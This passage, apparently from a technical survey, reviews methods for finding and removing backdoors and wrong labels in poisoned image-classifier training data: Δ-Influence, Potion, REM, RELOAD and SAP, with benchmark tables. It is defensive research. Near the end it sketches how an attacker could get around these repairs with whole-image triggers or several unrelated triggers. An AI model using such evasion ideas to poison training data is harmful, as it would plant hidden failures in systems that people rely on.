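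For example, suppose ten numbers average 5, and one of them is 14. With the loss ½(θ − z)², the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9 and H is 1. The formula predicts an average of 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 without that number, and the true average is 4.

Removing z also changes the loss on a test example t, by about I(z, t)/n, where

I(z, t) = ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

A large positive score means z supports the prediction on t, since the loss on t would rise without z. To trace the backdoor, the developer takes a patched picture of a truck that the model classifies as an airplane, keeps "airplane" as its label, and looks for the training pictures with the highest scores.

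In neural networks the estimate is less reliable, because training rarely ends at an exact minimum and H is too large to compute. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that approximate the scores, EK-FAC and TRAK, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. EK-FAC found 67% of the pictures with a patch, but only 2.8% of the pictures it flagged had one. It must have flagged about 12,000 pictures, nearly a quarter of the dataset. One likely reason for the false flags is that many clean pictures, such as ordinary airplanes, also make "airplane" more probable.

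### Tracing a backdoor with Δ-Influence

Li and colleagues' own method looks at how the scores change when the test example changes:

1. Start with the trained model, all the training data and one test picture that the bad data affects, such as the patched truck.
2. Make several altered copies of the test picture. Give each a random new label and apply an ordinary transformation, such as blurring, rotation or a change of color.
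3. For each training picture and each copy, subtract the original influence score from the score for the copy.
4. Flag the training picture if the score falls by more than a set amount for nearly all the copies.
5. Give the flagged pictures to an unlearning method, or retrain without them.

A patched training picture supports the combination of patch and "airplane". When the label becomes "frog", that support disappears, and the score drops for copy after copy. The scores of clean pictures usually change less and in no consistent direction. (Li and colleagues print the influence formula with a minus sign, but the drop they describe fits the sign used here.)

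They tested three attacks with 500 poisoned pictures each. The frequency trigger is a nearly invisible pattern over the whole picture, combined with a wrong label. Witches' Brew, which Pawelczyk and colleagues also used, is a gradient-matching attack on a single test picture. The third attack uses a small patch. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for unusual groups in the network's last hidden layer, while frequency analysis uses a classifier trained on artificial triggers. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned pictures found, followed by the precision.

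| Detector | Frequency trigger | Witches' Brew | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88.3 / 1.3 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 88.3 / 3.6 |
| Activation clustering | 99.1 / 2.2 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 94.9 / 2.2 |
| Frequency analysis | 3.2 / 0.4 | 93.6 / 10.2 | 72.3 / 8.0 |
| TRAK | 70.6 / 1.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 93.6 / 1.9 |
| EK-FAC | 100 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 67.1 / 2.8 |
| Δ-Influence | 100 / 13.3 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 99.1 / 17.6 |

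Flagging pictures at random would give a precision of 1%, so TRAK and EK-FAC were no better than chance on Witches' Brew. Δ-Influence was much more precise than the other detectors on the two triggers. But on Witches' Brew, frequency analysis was three times as precise as Δ-Influence and found nearly five times as much of the poison, so Li and colleagues are wrong that Δ-Influence always had the highest precision.

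Retraining without the pictures that Δ-Influence flagged cut the success rate of all three attacks below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The next best detectors, activation clustering and EK-FAC, did this in three of the six cases. Changing the label mattered most for finding the poison. With new labels but no transformations, the method still found 97.5% of the patched pictures, though precision fell to 4%.

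Using more affected test pictures also helps. On Imagenette, a dataset of ten ImageNet classes, Li and colleagues poisoned about a tenth of the training pictures. Δ-Influence found all the patched pictures, and its precision rose from 49% with one test picture to 67% with five. Using ten instead of five added almost nothing.

The method starts from an error the finished model makes, but the developer in the running example has 50 bad training pictures. If the trigger is a visible patch, the developer can easily get such an error by adding the patch to a clean picture and checking that the model misclassifies it. Li and colleagues report that starting from a known bad training picture also works for both triggers. For Witches' Brew, starting from a poisoned training picture found 84% of the poison on CIFAR-100, and retraining stopped the attack. On CIFAR-10 it found 8.4%, and the attack still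 succeeded every time. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned pictures jointly cause the error on the target but have much weaker links to one another.

Li and colleagues tuned the detectors' thresholds on a small validation set. A developer needs some known bad examples to do the same, and can use the 50 pictures for this too.

They also gave the flagged pictures to five unlearning methods. Retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data removed the poison and kept accuracy high. SCRUB and SSD removed it too, but lost much more accuracy because most of the flagged pictures were clean, and the bad teacher method failed. This nearly reverses the benchmark's result at α = 0.1, where SSD removed the backdoor and retraining did not. SSD works best with a small forget set that contains only poisoned pictures, whereas retraining needs a nearly complete set but can tolerate many clean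 pictures.

### The cost of false alarms

Precision is low in these experiments mainly because good pictures are so numerous. In the running example, the retain set contains 450 bad pictures and 49,500 good ones. If a detector finds a share r of the bad pictures and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

precision = 450r / (450r + 49,500f)

The table shows three invented settings of one detector. The last column counts the 50 pictures that the developer already had.

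| Setting | r | f | Bad pictures flagged | Good pictures flagged | Bad pictures left | New α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 225 | about 50 | 225 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 360 | 495 | 90 | 0.82 |
| Loose | 98% | 10% | 441 | 4,950 | 9 | 0.98 |

The strict setting has by far the best precision, 82%, but retraining would fail because the 225 patched pictures left in the training data are more than enough to teach the model the backdoor. The medium setting is borderline. The loose setting has a precision of only 8%, but it is the safest choice if the developer plans to retrain.

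The looser setting also removes a tenth of the good pictures. Li and colleagues' experiment with Witches' Brew gives a rough idea of the effect on accuracy. A model retrained without about 2,800 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and some of the poison reached 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for a model retrained without only poisoned pictures. For random mislabels, a stricter setting makes more sense because each missed error leaves one wrong label, each false alarm removes one correct label, and there is no threshold at which the whole problem disappears.

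People can also check the flagged pictures before deleting them. At five seconds a picture, this would take a little over an hour for the medium setting and seven and a half hours for the loose one, compared with 69 hours for the whole retain set. But checking only works if the reviewers can see what is wrong, so it can't be used for the frequency trigger.

Precision measured on one dataset may not carry over to another. In the experiment with 20% wrong labels, confident learning wrongly flagged about 4,200 of the 40,000 correct labels, or 11%. If it found bad pictures and raised false alarms at the same rates in the running example, it would flag 387 bad pictures and about 5,200 good ones, and its precision would drop from 67% to 7%. A model trained on cleaner data would probably raise fewer false alarms, but precision would still suffer because good pictures far outnumber bad ones.

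### When deleting part of the bad data is enough

Δ-Influence found only about 97 of the 500 Witches' Brew pictures in CIFAR-10, yet retraining without the flagged pictures stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues removed the other 403 instead, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few of the poisoned pictures cause nearly all the damage. But the flagged pictures also included the 2,800 clean ones, and removing those may have contributed to the result, so removing only the 97 would have been a better test.

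Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, study in general how small a well-chosen deletion can be. They treat the unwanted examples as draws from a distribution U and the wanted ones as draws from W. After the deletion, the remaining data has a distribution P that should satisfy

KL(U‖P) ≥ a

KL(W‖P) ≤ b

The first condition makes the remaining data differ enough from the unwanted data, and the second keeps it close to the wanted data. Allouah and colleagues solve the case in which all three distributions are bell curves of the same width. With K = KL(U‖W), the smallest possible b for any a ≥ K is

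b = (√a − √K)²

The developer can therefore make the data as different from U as W is without any loss. Going further also means moving away from the wanted data, which someone correcting a model has no reason to do. The practical question is then how many deletions it takes to bring P close to W.

Their selective rule deletes the unwanted examples that lie farthest from the center of the wanted ones, because these shift the average most. In a simplified form of their bounds, which ignores constants, random deletion must remove a share 1 − √b of the unwanted examples, and selective deletion must remove a share 1 − b^(1/4). For b = 0.01, random deletion must remove 90% of them and selective deletion 68%.

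In simulations with two similar bell curves, selective deletion reached half of the possible separation after removing 18% of the unwanted points, while random deletion needed 65%. Selective deletion helped less on real data. To halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, Allouah and colleagues had to delete 50% of the cat pictures when they chose them selectively and 80% when they chose at random. For spam messages, the figures were 75% and 90%. Half of the cat pictures and three quarters of the spam are not small subsets, although *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, the version published in 2026, states that the influence of unwanted data often lies in a small subset of its examples.

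Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergences with a guessing test. An observer tries to tell the remaining data from the unwanted data, and then from the wanted data. The first task must be at least as easy as telling apart two standard bell curves whose centers are a distance u apart, and the second at least as hard as for a distance w. If the unwanted and wanted data are themselves bell-shaped with centers D apart, both conditions can hold exactly when

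u ≤ D + w

This is the same trade-off as in Allouah and colleagues' formula, and it holds for data of any dimension.

The two papers seem to disagree about when careful selection helps. In Allouah and colleagues' simulations, it helped most when the unwanted and wanted data were similar. Pandey and Kulkarni find that, in one dimension, their guarantee for selective deletion is better than the one for random deletion only if the two kinds of data are far enough apart and the developer deletes at least about half of the unwanted examples. But they compare only guarantees, and either method may perform better than its guarantee.

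Neither framework is well suited to a backdoor. If clean pictures never contain the patch, KL(U‖P) is ln(1/s), where s is the share of patched pictures in the data. With all 500 patched pictures still in the data, KL(U‖P) is ln 100, or about 4.6, while KL(W‖P) is only 0.01. By these measures, the data is already far from U and close to W before the developer deletes anything, yet a model trained on it has the backdoor.

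Allouah and colleagues' guarantee for the retrained model doesn't help here either. It sets a minimum for how much worse the model fits the unwanted examples than the best possible model would. The minimum is KL(U‖P) minus the divergence between the inputs without their labels. For the patch, the two terms are equal, so the minimum is zero. The guarantee is more useful for swapped labels, where mislabeled and correctly labeled cats look alike. There the minimum rises from ln 2 (0.7) with no deletions to ln 6 (1.8) when the developer has deleted 80% of the wrong labels at random.

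Deleting fewer examples can save computation, since many unlearning methods need more of it as the forget set grows. But both frameworks require the developer to have already sorted the examples into wanted and unwanted. Pandey and Kulkarni call this a basic limitation and leave for future work the case where the wanted set is incomplete or contains errors, as it does when 450 patched pictures remain in the retain set.

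## Algorithms designed for partly identified corruption

A developer who has found only some of the bad data may have to repair the model while the rest remains in the retain set. In Goel and colleagues' benchmark, when 450 of the 500 patched pictures remained there, only Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by almost nine points. Researchers have since developed three algorithms to improve on this result. Potion refines SSD. REM trains on the contaminated data but steers the damage into extra neurons, which it then deletes. RELOAD resets some of the model's parameters and fine-tunes the result.

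### How Potion measures importance

SSD shrinks a parameter if its importance on the forget set is many times its importance on all the training data. *Potion* traces much of SSD's accuracy loss to errors in this ratio. If a parameter's importance on the training data is 0.001 but is estimated as 0.0001, the ratio is ten times too high, and SSD may shrink a parameter that the model needs for ordinary pictures. The same absolute error would barely change the ratio for a parameter with an importance of 0.1.

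Potion uses a measure that produces fewer extreme values. Let f(x) be the list of the model's outputs for a picture x, and ‖f(x)‖ its length as a vector. The importance of parameter θᵢ is

Ωᵢ = average over x of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ|

This needs no labels. An earlier label-free version of SSD used the square of the length. By the chain rule,

∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ = 2‖f(x)‖ · ∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ

so squaring gives extra weight to pictures with large outputs and spreads the importance values more widely. The choice of exponent rests on a simulation with random outputs, in which exponents of 0.5, 2 and 3 all gave more extreme values than 1.

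### How many parameters to dampen

Potion then searches for the smallest change that removes the trigger:

1. Compute the importances once on all the training data and once on the forget set, and rank the parameters by the ratio of the two.
2. Dampen a very small share of the parameters, starting with the highest ratios.
3. Measure how often the model still gives the forget set pictures their bad labels.
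4. If this share is above 20% of its original value, go back to the original parameters and dampen more of them. Otherwise stop.

The percentage of parameters dampened is log(1 + 100s), where s grows by 10% at each round. Each round takes about 0.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 because the slow part, computing the importances, happens only once. The whole repair took 11 seconds on average, compared with 141 for retraining.

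The search stops at 20% rather than zero because about a tenth of the patched pictures actually show airplanes, so going below 10% would require making the model misclassify real airplanes. The scoring rule in Goel and colleagues' benchmark rewards every changed prediction, and *Potion* suggests that this caused some of SSD's larger accuracy losses there.

The search also ignores accuracy on the retain set, because that accuracy falls when a repair works. The repaired model assigns the undiscovered patched pictures to their true classes instead of "airplane", which counts as new errors because their recorded labels are wrong. Potion relies instead on a pattern seen in experiments, where the share of forget-set pictures given the bad label drops sharply once the trigger stops working, and accuracy on clean pictures suffers seriously only after that.

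### From half the poison to a single picture

The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 patched pictures, and ten values of α from 0.1 to 1. Another test gave each method a single patched picture. In the table, "healed" is accuracy on patched test pictures, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. The accuracy changes are measured on unpatched pictures, in percentage points.

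| Method | Healed, average over α (%) | Accuracy change | Healed, one picture (%) | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72 | −1.41 | 68.01 | −1.34 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.52 | −3.76 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| SSD | 83.41 | −5.68 | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 40.68 | +0.04 | 19.49 | +0.11 |
| No repair | 18.24 | 0.00 | 18.24 | 0.00 |

The search alone cut SSD's accuracy loss by a third, and the new importance measure accounts for the rest of the improvement. (The paper credits the search with a larger reduction, to 46% of the original loss, but that figure matches results that also use the label-free measure.)

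Potion's success hardly depends on α. When all the poison was identified, Potion healed 94.5% of it, barely more than its average of 93.7%, while retraining healed 99.99%. Potion's failures are therefore mostly due to imprecise dampening rather than undiscovered examples.

With only one picture in the forget set, the results varied widely. The stopping rule is also crude, because the share of bad labels can only be 0% or 100%. The search stops as soon as that picture changes class, even if the trigger still works on others. This may explain why smaller steps did worse. Raising s by 1% per round instead of 10% reduced the healed share to 50%, while doubling s each round increased the share to 81%.

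*Potion* also reports tests with a Vision Transformer, a different type of image network, and with two more triggers: a faint sine wave over the whole picture and a patch in a randomly chosen corner. Imagenette has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The settings were the same as before.

| Trigger | Dataset | No repair, healed (%) | Retraining (%) | Potion (%) | Potion's accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
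| Fixed patch | Imagenette | 12.6 | 25.8 | 97.3 | −0.5 |
| Sine wave | Imagenette | 14.3 | 26.2 | 80.8 | −2.1 |
| Moving patch | Imagenette | 56.3 | 65.4 | 97.7 | −1.6 |
| Fixed patch | ImageNet | 11.0 | 39.8 | 70.8 | −0.4 |
| Sine wave | ImageNet | 43.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 | −0.7 |
| Moving patch | ImageNet | 53.8 | 70.6 | 96.9 | −0.5 |

The model had only partly learned the moving patch, which helps explain why it looks like an easy case. More than half of the patched pictures got the right label without any repair. With a single known picture, no method removed the patch at all, presumably because one picture shows it in only one corner.

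The sine wave was the hardest trigger. The proposed explanation is that a pattern mixed into the whole picture is harder to separate from ordinary features than a patch in one place. With this trigger on ImageNet, Potion healed only three percentage points more than retraining did. Even the fixed patch left a wide gap on ImageNet, perhaps because when a picture stops triggering the backdoor, the model can still assign it to any of 999 wrong classes.

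*Potion* reports no experiments on plain wrong labels. It treats them as unsuitable for this kind of repair because the mislabeled examples have no common feature to remove.

### A map of correction tasks

Schoepf and colleagues, two of whom had also developed Potion, asked where such specialized methods stop working. They classified correction tasks by the identified fraction α and by statistical regularity, or how much the bad examples resemble one another.

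To measure regularity, they recommend an existing consistency score, adapted to bad data. For a bad example with input x and bad label y,

C(x, y) = average of Pr[f(x) = y]

over models f trained on random subsets of the other bad examples, from very small subsets to nearly all of them. A high score means that the other bad examples are enough to predict this one's wrong label. The patched pictures should score close to 1, since all of them are labeled "airplane". Random mislabels should score near chance. Swapped cats and dogs should fall in between: the other swapped pictures teach a model to call cats "dog", but a few hundred pictures are not enough to tell the two animals apart reliably.

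Their three test tasks follow this order, with random mislabels at the bottom of the map, interclass confusion in the middle and the patch at the top. On CIFAR-10, each task has 1,000 corrupted pictures. For interclass confusion, that is only a tenth of the pictures in the two classes. Goel and colleagues had swapped the labels on half of the pictures in their two classes, which is much harder to repair.

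### What a few leftover examples can do

The two axes interact. Suppose a developer has found 500 of 1,000 corrupted pictures, deletes them and retrains. If the corrupted pictures had random labels, the new model classifies about 90% of the deleted ones correctly, as it would other pictures it has never seen, but it memorizes the 500 wrong labels still in the data. It therefore classifies about 45% of the 1,000 corrupted pictures correctly.

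If the bad pictures carry a patch, the 500 that remain in the training data preserve the backdoor, and the new model correctly classifies only the tenth of patched pictures that actually show airplanes.

Schoepf and colleagues compared healing on the bad training pictures with healing on new ones across all their experiments. The two rose together almost in a straight line for the patch but showed little correlation for random mislabels, which supports the claim that a leftover random mislabel does little harm beyond its own picture.

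The map also explains why Potion fails on random mislabels. No small group of parameters stores them all, so the search has to dampen more and more of the network before the model stops predicting the bad labels on the forget set. The stopping rule, which limits the damage when there is a trigger, keeps the search going in this case until the model is badly damaged.

### Example-tied dropout

Developers can also contain memorized errors during the original training. Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced example-tied dropout in 2023 to limit memorization, and Schoepf and colleagues use it as a correction method. The method splits the neurons in each layer into two groups. The "generalization" neurons are active for every training example. Each example also activates its own fixed, random selection of the "memorization" neurons, called a mask. After training, the developer switches off all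 the memorization neurons.

Example-tied dropout helps with random mislabels but does almost nothing about the backdoor. A random mislabel contradicts what the shared neurons learn from thousands of correct pictures, so the model can most easily store it in neurons that few other examples use. Switching those neurons off removes it. Patched pictures have different masks but follow the same rule, so the model learns that rule in the shared neurons.

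The method never uses the forget set, yet across the whole map it scored slightly higher than retraining without that set (50.11 versus 48.52 on the healed share multiplied by utility). But the developer must use the method from the start, and it lowered accuracy on clean test pictures by about two points.

### REM step by step

Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) applies a similar idea after ordinary training:

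1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random parameters to the trained network.
2. **Remove.** Using only the forget set and the original neurons, push the model away from the bad labels until fewer than 20% of the forget set pictures still get them.
3. **Repair and redirect.** Train the expanded network on all the training data, including the forget set with its bad labels. Every forget set picture uses the same mask in the new neurons, and every other picture has a random mask of its own. Meanwhile, keep pushing the original neurons away from the bad labels on the forget set.
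4. **Drop.** Delete the new neurons.

For the second step, Schoepf and colleagues adapt negative preference optimization (NPO), which other researchers developed for language models. With its one setting at the value they use, the method maximizes

2 log(1 + L_f / L⁰_f)

where L_f is the loss on the forget set and L⁰_f is its value before the repair. The derivative with respect to L_f is 2/(L⁰_f + L_f), so the push weakens as the loss grows. Gradient ascent has no such brake. NPO still damages accuracy, and the third step has to restore it.

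The third step minimizes

2 log(1 + L_all / L⁰_all) − 2 log(1 + L_f / L⁰_f)

L_all is the loss on all the training data, computed with both the original and the new neurons, while L_f uses the original neurons alone. The first term fits the data, errors included. The second prevents the original neurons from fitting the known errors, so that those errors have to go into the new ones. (The paper prints this objective with the opposite sign, but its description of the method fits the sign used here.)

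The shared mask is meant to turn part of the new network into a channel for the bad data. In the running example, the 50 known pictures train this channel to associate the patch with "airplane". The other 450 pictures have random masks, each covering 20% of the new neurons, so an undiscovered picture activates only a fifth of the channel on average. Even so, the channel may account for part of the picture's wrong label, leaving less for the original neurons to learn.

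Random mislabels share no pattern that a channel could learn. For these, the individual masks probably account for most of the effect, as in example-tied dropout, because the network can memorize each undiscovered mislabel in its own selection of new neurons.

The developer has to remove the backdoor before adding new neurons. Otherwise, the existing neurons would already produce the wrong answers, so nothing in training would push the backdoor into the new ones.

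### REM's scores across the map

Schoepf and colleagues used a ResNet-9 at half its usual size and averaged each method's results over the three tasks and ten values of α. Here "healed" refers to the bad training pictures, and "utility" is accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Method | Healed (%) | Utility (%) | Healed × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 |
| REM after example-tied dropout | 83.26 | 88.05 | 73.19 |
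| NPO | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 | 55.50 |
| Example-tied dropout | 56.97 | 88.00 | 50.11 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 |
| SCRUB | 47.09 | 90.71 | 42.69 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 |
| No repair | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 |

REM had the highest score and lost no accuracy, using the same settings for every task. It took about 11% of the original training time, compared with 9% for Potion and 0.2% for gradient ascent.

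The small network inflates all these scores because it has less room to memorize errors. Without any repair, it classified 35% of the bad pictures correctly, compared with 15% for the full-size network. On the full-size network, REM scored 59.65, well below its headline figure, but still beat retraining, which fell to 40.41, and no repair, which fell to 13.78.

In a test on random mislabels with α = 0.5, REM healed about 77% of the 1,000 mislabeled pictures, averaged over three runs. Only 500 of these pictures were known and included in the forget set, so at least about 270 of the 500 unknown ones must have been healed too. The model may have classified some of those correctly before the repair.

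REM also had the highest score in two other tests. A Vision Transformer trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, scored 73.27 after REM and 67.14 after gradient ascent. This six-point gap is small given how little computation gradient ascent needs. On Imagenette with 100 corrupted images, REM scored 60.98 and SCRUB scored 54.52.

Potion's low average may be partly due to the experimental set-up. In a variant of the CIFAR-10 experiment with smaller masks, Potion scored 67.68 and came second to REM. Potion's results therefore differed greatly between the two experiments, although Schoepf and colleagues present the variant as evidence that results don't vary greatly with mask size. Potion has no masks of its own, so the change must come from the training of the original model or from some other difference between the experiments.

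The table below shows which parts of the third step matter. Without redirection, the repair uses ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

| Redirection | Continued push on the forget set | Healed × utility |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 73.40 |
| Yes | No | 71.38 |
| No | Yes | 69.82 |
| No | No (NPO alone) | 56.40 |

Leaving out redirection lowers the average by only 3.6 points, although Schoepf and colleagues call it essential. Either part alone provides most of the improvement over NPO. The average covers 30 tasks, so redirection may still be essential for some of them, such as backdoors at low α.

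They also tested an ideal version of REM that gives every bad picture the shared mask, including the undiscovered ones. No developer could use this version, but it sets an upper limit on REM's performance, and REM came close to that limit. They expect that masks with gradual rather than on-or-off values could close some of the remaining gap.

### RELOAD

Newatia and colleagues designed RELOAD for privacy deletion, so that a company could erase someone's data immediately and update the model later. At the end of training, the developer saves the gradient of the total loss over all the training data, g_D. After a deletion, the developer computes the same gradient on the retain set, g_r. Because gradients add up, the missing part must be the forget set's gradient:

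g_f = g_D − g_r

Someone correcting a model still has the bad examples and could compute g_f directly. The repair then has three stages:

1. **Ascent.** Take one step that raises the loss on the forget set: θ ← θ + λg_f.
2. **Reset.** Give each parameter θᵢ a "knowledge value", (|g_f,i| + ε) / (|g_D,i| + ε), where ε is a small constant. Reinitialize the parameters with the lowest values.
3. **Fine-tuning.** Train the whole model on the retain set.

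Newatia and colleagues reason that a low knowledge value means a parameter is already well adjusted to the forget set. This is nearly the reverse of SSD, which selects parameters with relatively high importance on the forget set. The reversal is only approximate because SSD squares each picture's gradient before averaging, while in RELOAD the gradients of different pictures can cancel out.

RELOAD's first two stages carry less information the better the model has converged. If training had reached an exact minimum, g_D would be zero and g_f would equal −g_r. Raising the loss on the forget set would then be the same step as lowering it on the retain set:

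θ + λg_f = θ − λg_r

If training reached an exact minimum, the knowledge values would depend only on |g_f,i|, which would equal |g_r,i| for every parameter. A low value would then identify parameters that are well adjusted to both sets, including those the model needs for clean pictures. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, so the saved gradient can still distinguish the two sets to some extent.

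### RELOAD's results with one tenth identified

Newatia and colleagues tested corrective unlearning on Goel and colleagues' benchmark. When 100 CIFAR-10 pictures are patched, α = 0.1 means that ten of them are known and 90 are unknown. They report high corrected accuracy for RELOAD at every value of α, and better results than the older methods in most experiments when α was low. They plot corrected accuracy without giving exact figures, so RELOAD's results are hard to compare with those of Potion or REM.

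The next table shows the figures they do give for the change in retain accuracy, in percentage points averaged over α, and for running time, as a share of retraining time.

| Corruption | Before repair (%) | RELOAD | Retraining | RELOAD's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 patched | 90.97 | −8.14 | +1.25 | 29% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 patched | 74.20 | −13.22 | +0.71 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 swapped labels | 92.81 | −1.14 | +0.95 | 14% |
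| CIFAR-100, 500 swapped labels | 73.81 | −4.93 | +1.13 | 14% |

On the CIFAR-10 backdoor, RELOAD loses nearly as much accuracy as SSD did in the original benchmark, and on the CIFAR-100 backdoor it loses much more than SSD. A likely reason is that RELOAD reinitialized more of the parameters for the backdoors (40% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100) than for swapped labels in CIFAR-100 (9%).

These percentages came from a separate automated search for each combination of dataset and corruption. A developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption remains would find it hard to choose between them. Results also varied between experiments. With 100 patched CIFAR-10 pictures, the standard method lost 2.84 points in a comparison of RELOAD's variants but 7.83 in the main experiment. With 100 swapped labels in CIFAR-100, the average loss was 26 points, with a standard deviation of 30, so some of the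 repaired models must have been close to useless.

On the CIFAR-100 backdoor, the bad teacher method had higher corrected accuracy than RELOAD, although it took 68% as long as retraining. This is surprising because Goel and colleagues found that the bad teacher did poorly on both kinds of corruption.

### Why fine-tuning might not restore the backdoor

RELOAD ends by training the model on all the undiscovered patched pictures, which number 90, 450 or 900 at α = 0.1. Goel and colleagues' results imply that 100 patched pictures are enough for a new model to learn the backdoor. No one has explained why the backdoor doesn't come back when RELOAD trains on them.

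RELOAD may stop too early to relearn the patch. On the backdoor tasks, its fine-tuning used less than a fifth of the original learning rate, and the whole repair took about a quarter to a third as long as retraining. It also left the model 8 to 13 points less accurate on ordinary pictures, and a model that hasn't fully relearned those may not have relearned the patch either.

One of RELOAD's variants supports the same conclusion. It selected parameters by the direction of the gradients instead of their size, and kept or slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures, but its corrected accuracy was much lower. However, models usually learn a simple trigger faster than ordinary classes, so a short repair should not by itself prevent the backdoor from returning. Measuring both accuracies as fine-tuning continues would settle the question. If the backdoor returns as ordinary accuracy recovers,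 RELOAD's success depends on stopping early.

Whether training starts from a new network or an already trained one may matter too. A new network has to learn everything at once, and relying on the patch is an easy way to lower its loss. A network that already classifies most pictures correctly has small gradients on clean data, but an undiscovered patched picture still produces a large one because its label conflicts with the network's prediction. This should make the network relearn the backdoor. But relearning is not inevitable, since SCRUB kept a backdoor out of the medical image classifier through 800 further steps on contaminated data.

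REM is better evidence that a model can train on contaminated data and end up both accurate and free of the backdoor. Schoepf and colleagues tracked one run of REM against the patch backdoor at α = 0.5 over five epochs. At first, the original neurons alone assigned the attacker's label to 99% of the patched images. By the end, they did so for only about 10%, roughly the share that really belong to that class. With the new neurons switched on, the network still assigned the attacker's label, which shows that the association had moved to the neurons REM deletes.

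Potion, like SSD, avoids the problem by never training on the retain set, but this also means that it can't repair its own damage.

### Where each method has been tested

| Method | Kinds of corruption | Smallest forget set | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | Fixed patch, moving patch, sine wave | One picture | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette, ImageNet |
| REM | Random mislabels, interclass confusion, patch | α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, SVHN, Imagenette |
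| RELOAD | Interclass confusion, patch | α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |

Potion has the strongest results for a fixed trigger and is the only one of the three with correction tests on a dataset as large as ImageNet. REM covers the most of the map, but its tests used small images or small datasets, and its test of interclass confusion was mild. RELOAD's correction tests covered high and medium regularity but not random mislabels. No experiment in these papers compares RELOAD with Potion or REM.

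The methods also differ in what the developer must keep. REM and RELOAD need access to the full training set at the time of the repair. Potion needs it only once, to compute the importances, and the developer can do that in advance.

Potion is the best-supported choice for a developer who has found a few pictures with the same small patch. REM has better evidence for cases where the bad examples seem to have nothing in common or their nature is unclear. RELOAD is hard to recommend for a backdoor because of the expected accuracy losses, though these were much smaller for swapped labels in CIFAR-10.

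All the triggers in these experiments are standard attacks or simple variations, and none was designed to defeat the repair. *Potion* acknowledges that publishing a defense lets attackers look for ways around it. Its results suggest that an attacker could do this by replacing the patch with a pattern spread across the whole picture. An attacker who knew that the developer used REM could plant several unrelated triggers, so that a forget set containing only one of them would train a channel that is little use against the others.

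## Correcting a model without the original bad examples

Potion, REM and RELOAD all need someone to identify at least one bad training example, and sometimes nobody can. A company may have bought its model from a supplier that keeps the training data private, or it may have deleted the data after training. If a user then reports that a white sticker makes the model classify a truck as an airplane, the company has no forget set. In other cases the company still has the data, but nobody knows which labels are wrong.

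Two methods replace the forget set with data that is easier to get. Scaled Activation Projection (SAP) uses training examples that are probably clean. Corrective Unlearning in Task Space (CUTS) uses a proxy set of new examples made to imitate the corruption.

### How SAP works

*SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a network fits wrong labels by producing unusual activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). It weakens the kinds of activation that clean examples rarely produce.

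The method first picks a trusted set, the 1,000 training examples on which the model has the lowest loss. A wrong label usually conflicts with what the model has learned from similar pictures, so the examples that it fits best are probably labeled correctly. An expert could also choose them by hand. SAP then repeats the following steps for each layer with weight matrix W:

1. Run the trusted examples through the network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
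2. Compute the singular value decomposition R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions u₁, u₂, … at right angles to one another. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … in Σ measure how far the trusted inputs extend along each direction.
3. Calculate each direction's share of the total, vᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).
4. Turn the share into a factor between 0 and 1, λᵢ = s·vᵢ / ((s − 1)vᵢ + 1), where s is the method's only setting.
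5. Build the projection P = UΛUᵀ, where Λ has the factors on its diagonal. Multiplying an input by P keeps the fraction λᵢ of its part along uᵢ.
6. Replace W with WP.

The last step works because W(Pa) = (WP)a for any input a. Changing the weights once has the same effect as projecting every future input, so the repaired model runs as fast as before.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers that are nearly always equal on the trusted examples, as in (4, 4) or (2, 2). Then u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 is the direction in which both numbers rise equally, and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2 is the direction in which they differ. If u₁ has a share of 0.99, u₂ has a share of 0.01, and s is 10, the factors are 0.999 for u₁ and 0.092 for u₂.

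A mislabeled picture produces (5, 3), which is (4, 4) + (1, −1). The projection keeps nearly all of the first part and 9% of the second, which gives about (4.09, 3.90). Before the repair, a neuron with weights (2, −1) output 7 for this picture and 4 for the typical input (4, 4). After the repair, its weights are about (0.64, 0.36), and it outputs 4.27 for the picture and 4.00 for the typical input.

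A direction loses half its strength when its share is 1/(s + 1). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of directions, most with tiny shares, so s has to be much larger than 10. Setting s to 30,000 worked well in all the tests with artificial noise.

Kodge and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate two spirals of points in a plane. When they flipped 10% of the labels, test accuracy fell by 4.8%, and the boundary between the classes became ragged. SAP smoothed the boundary and recovered accuracy.

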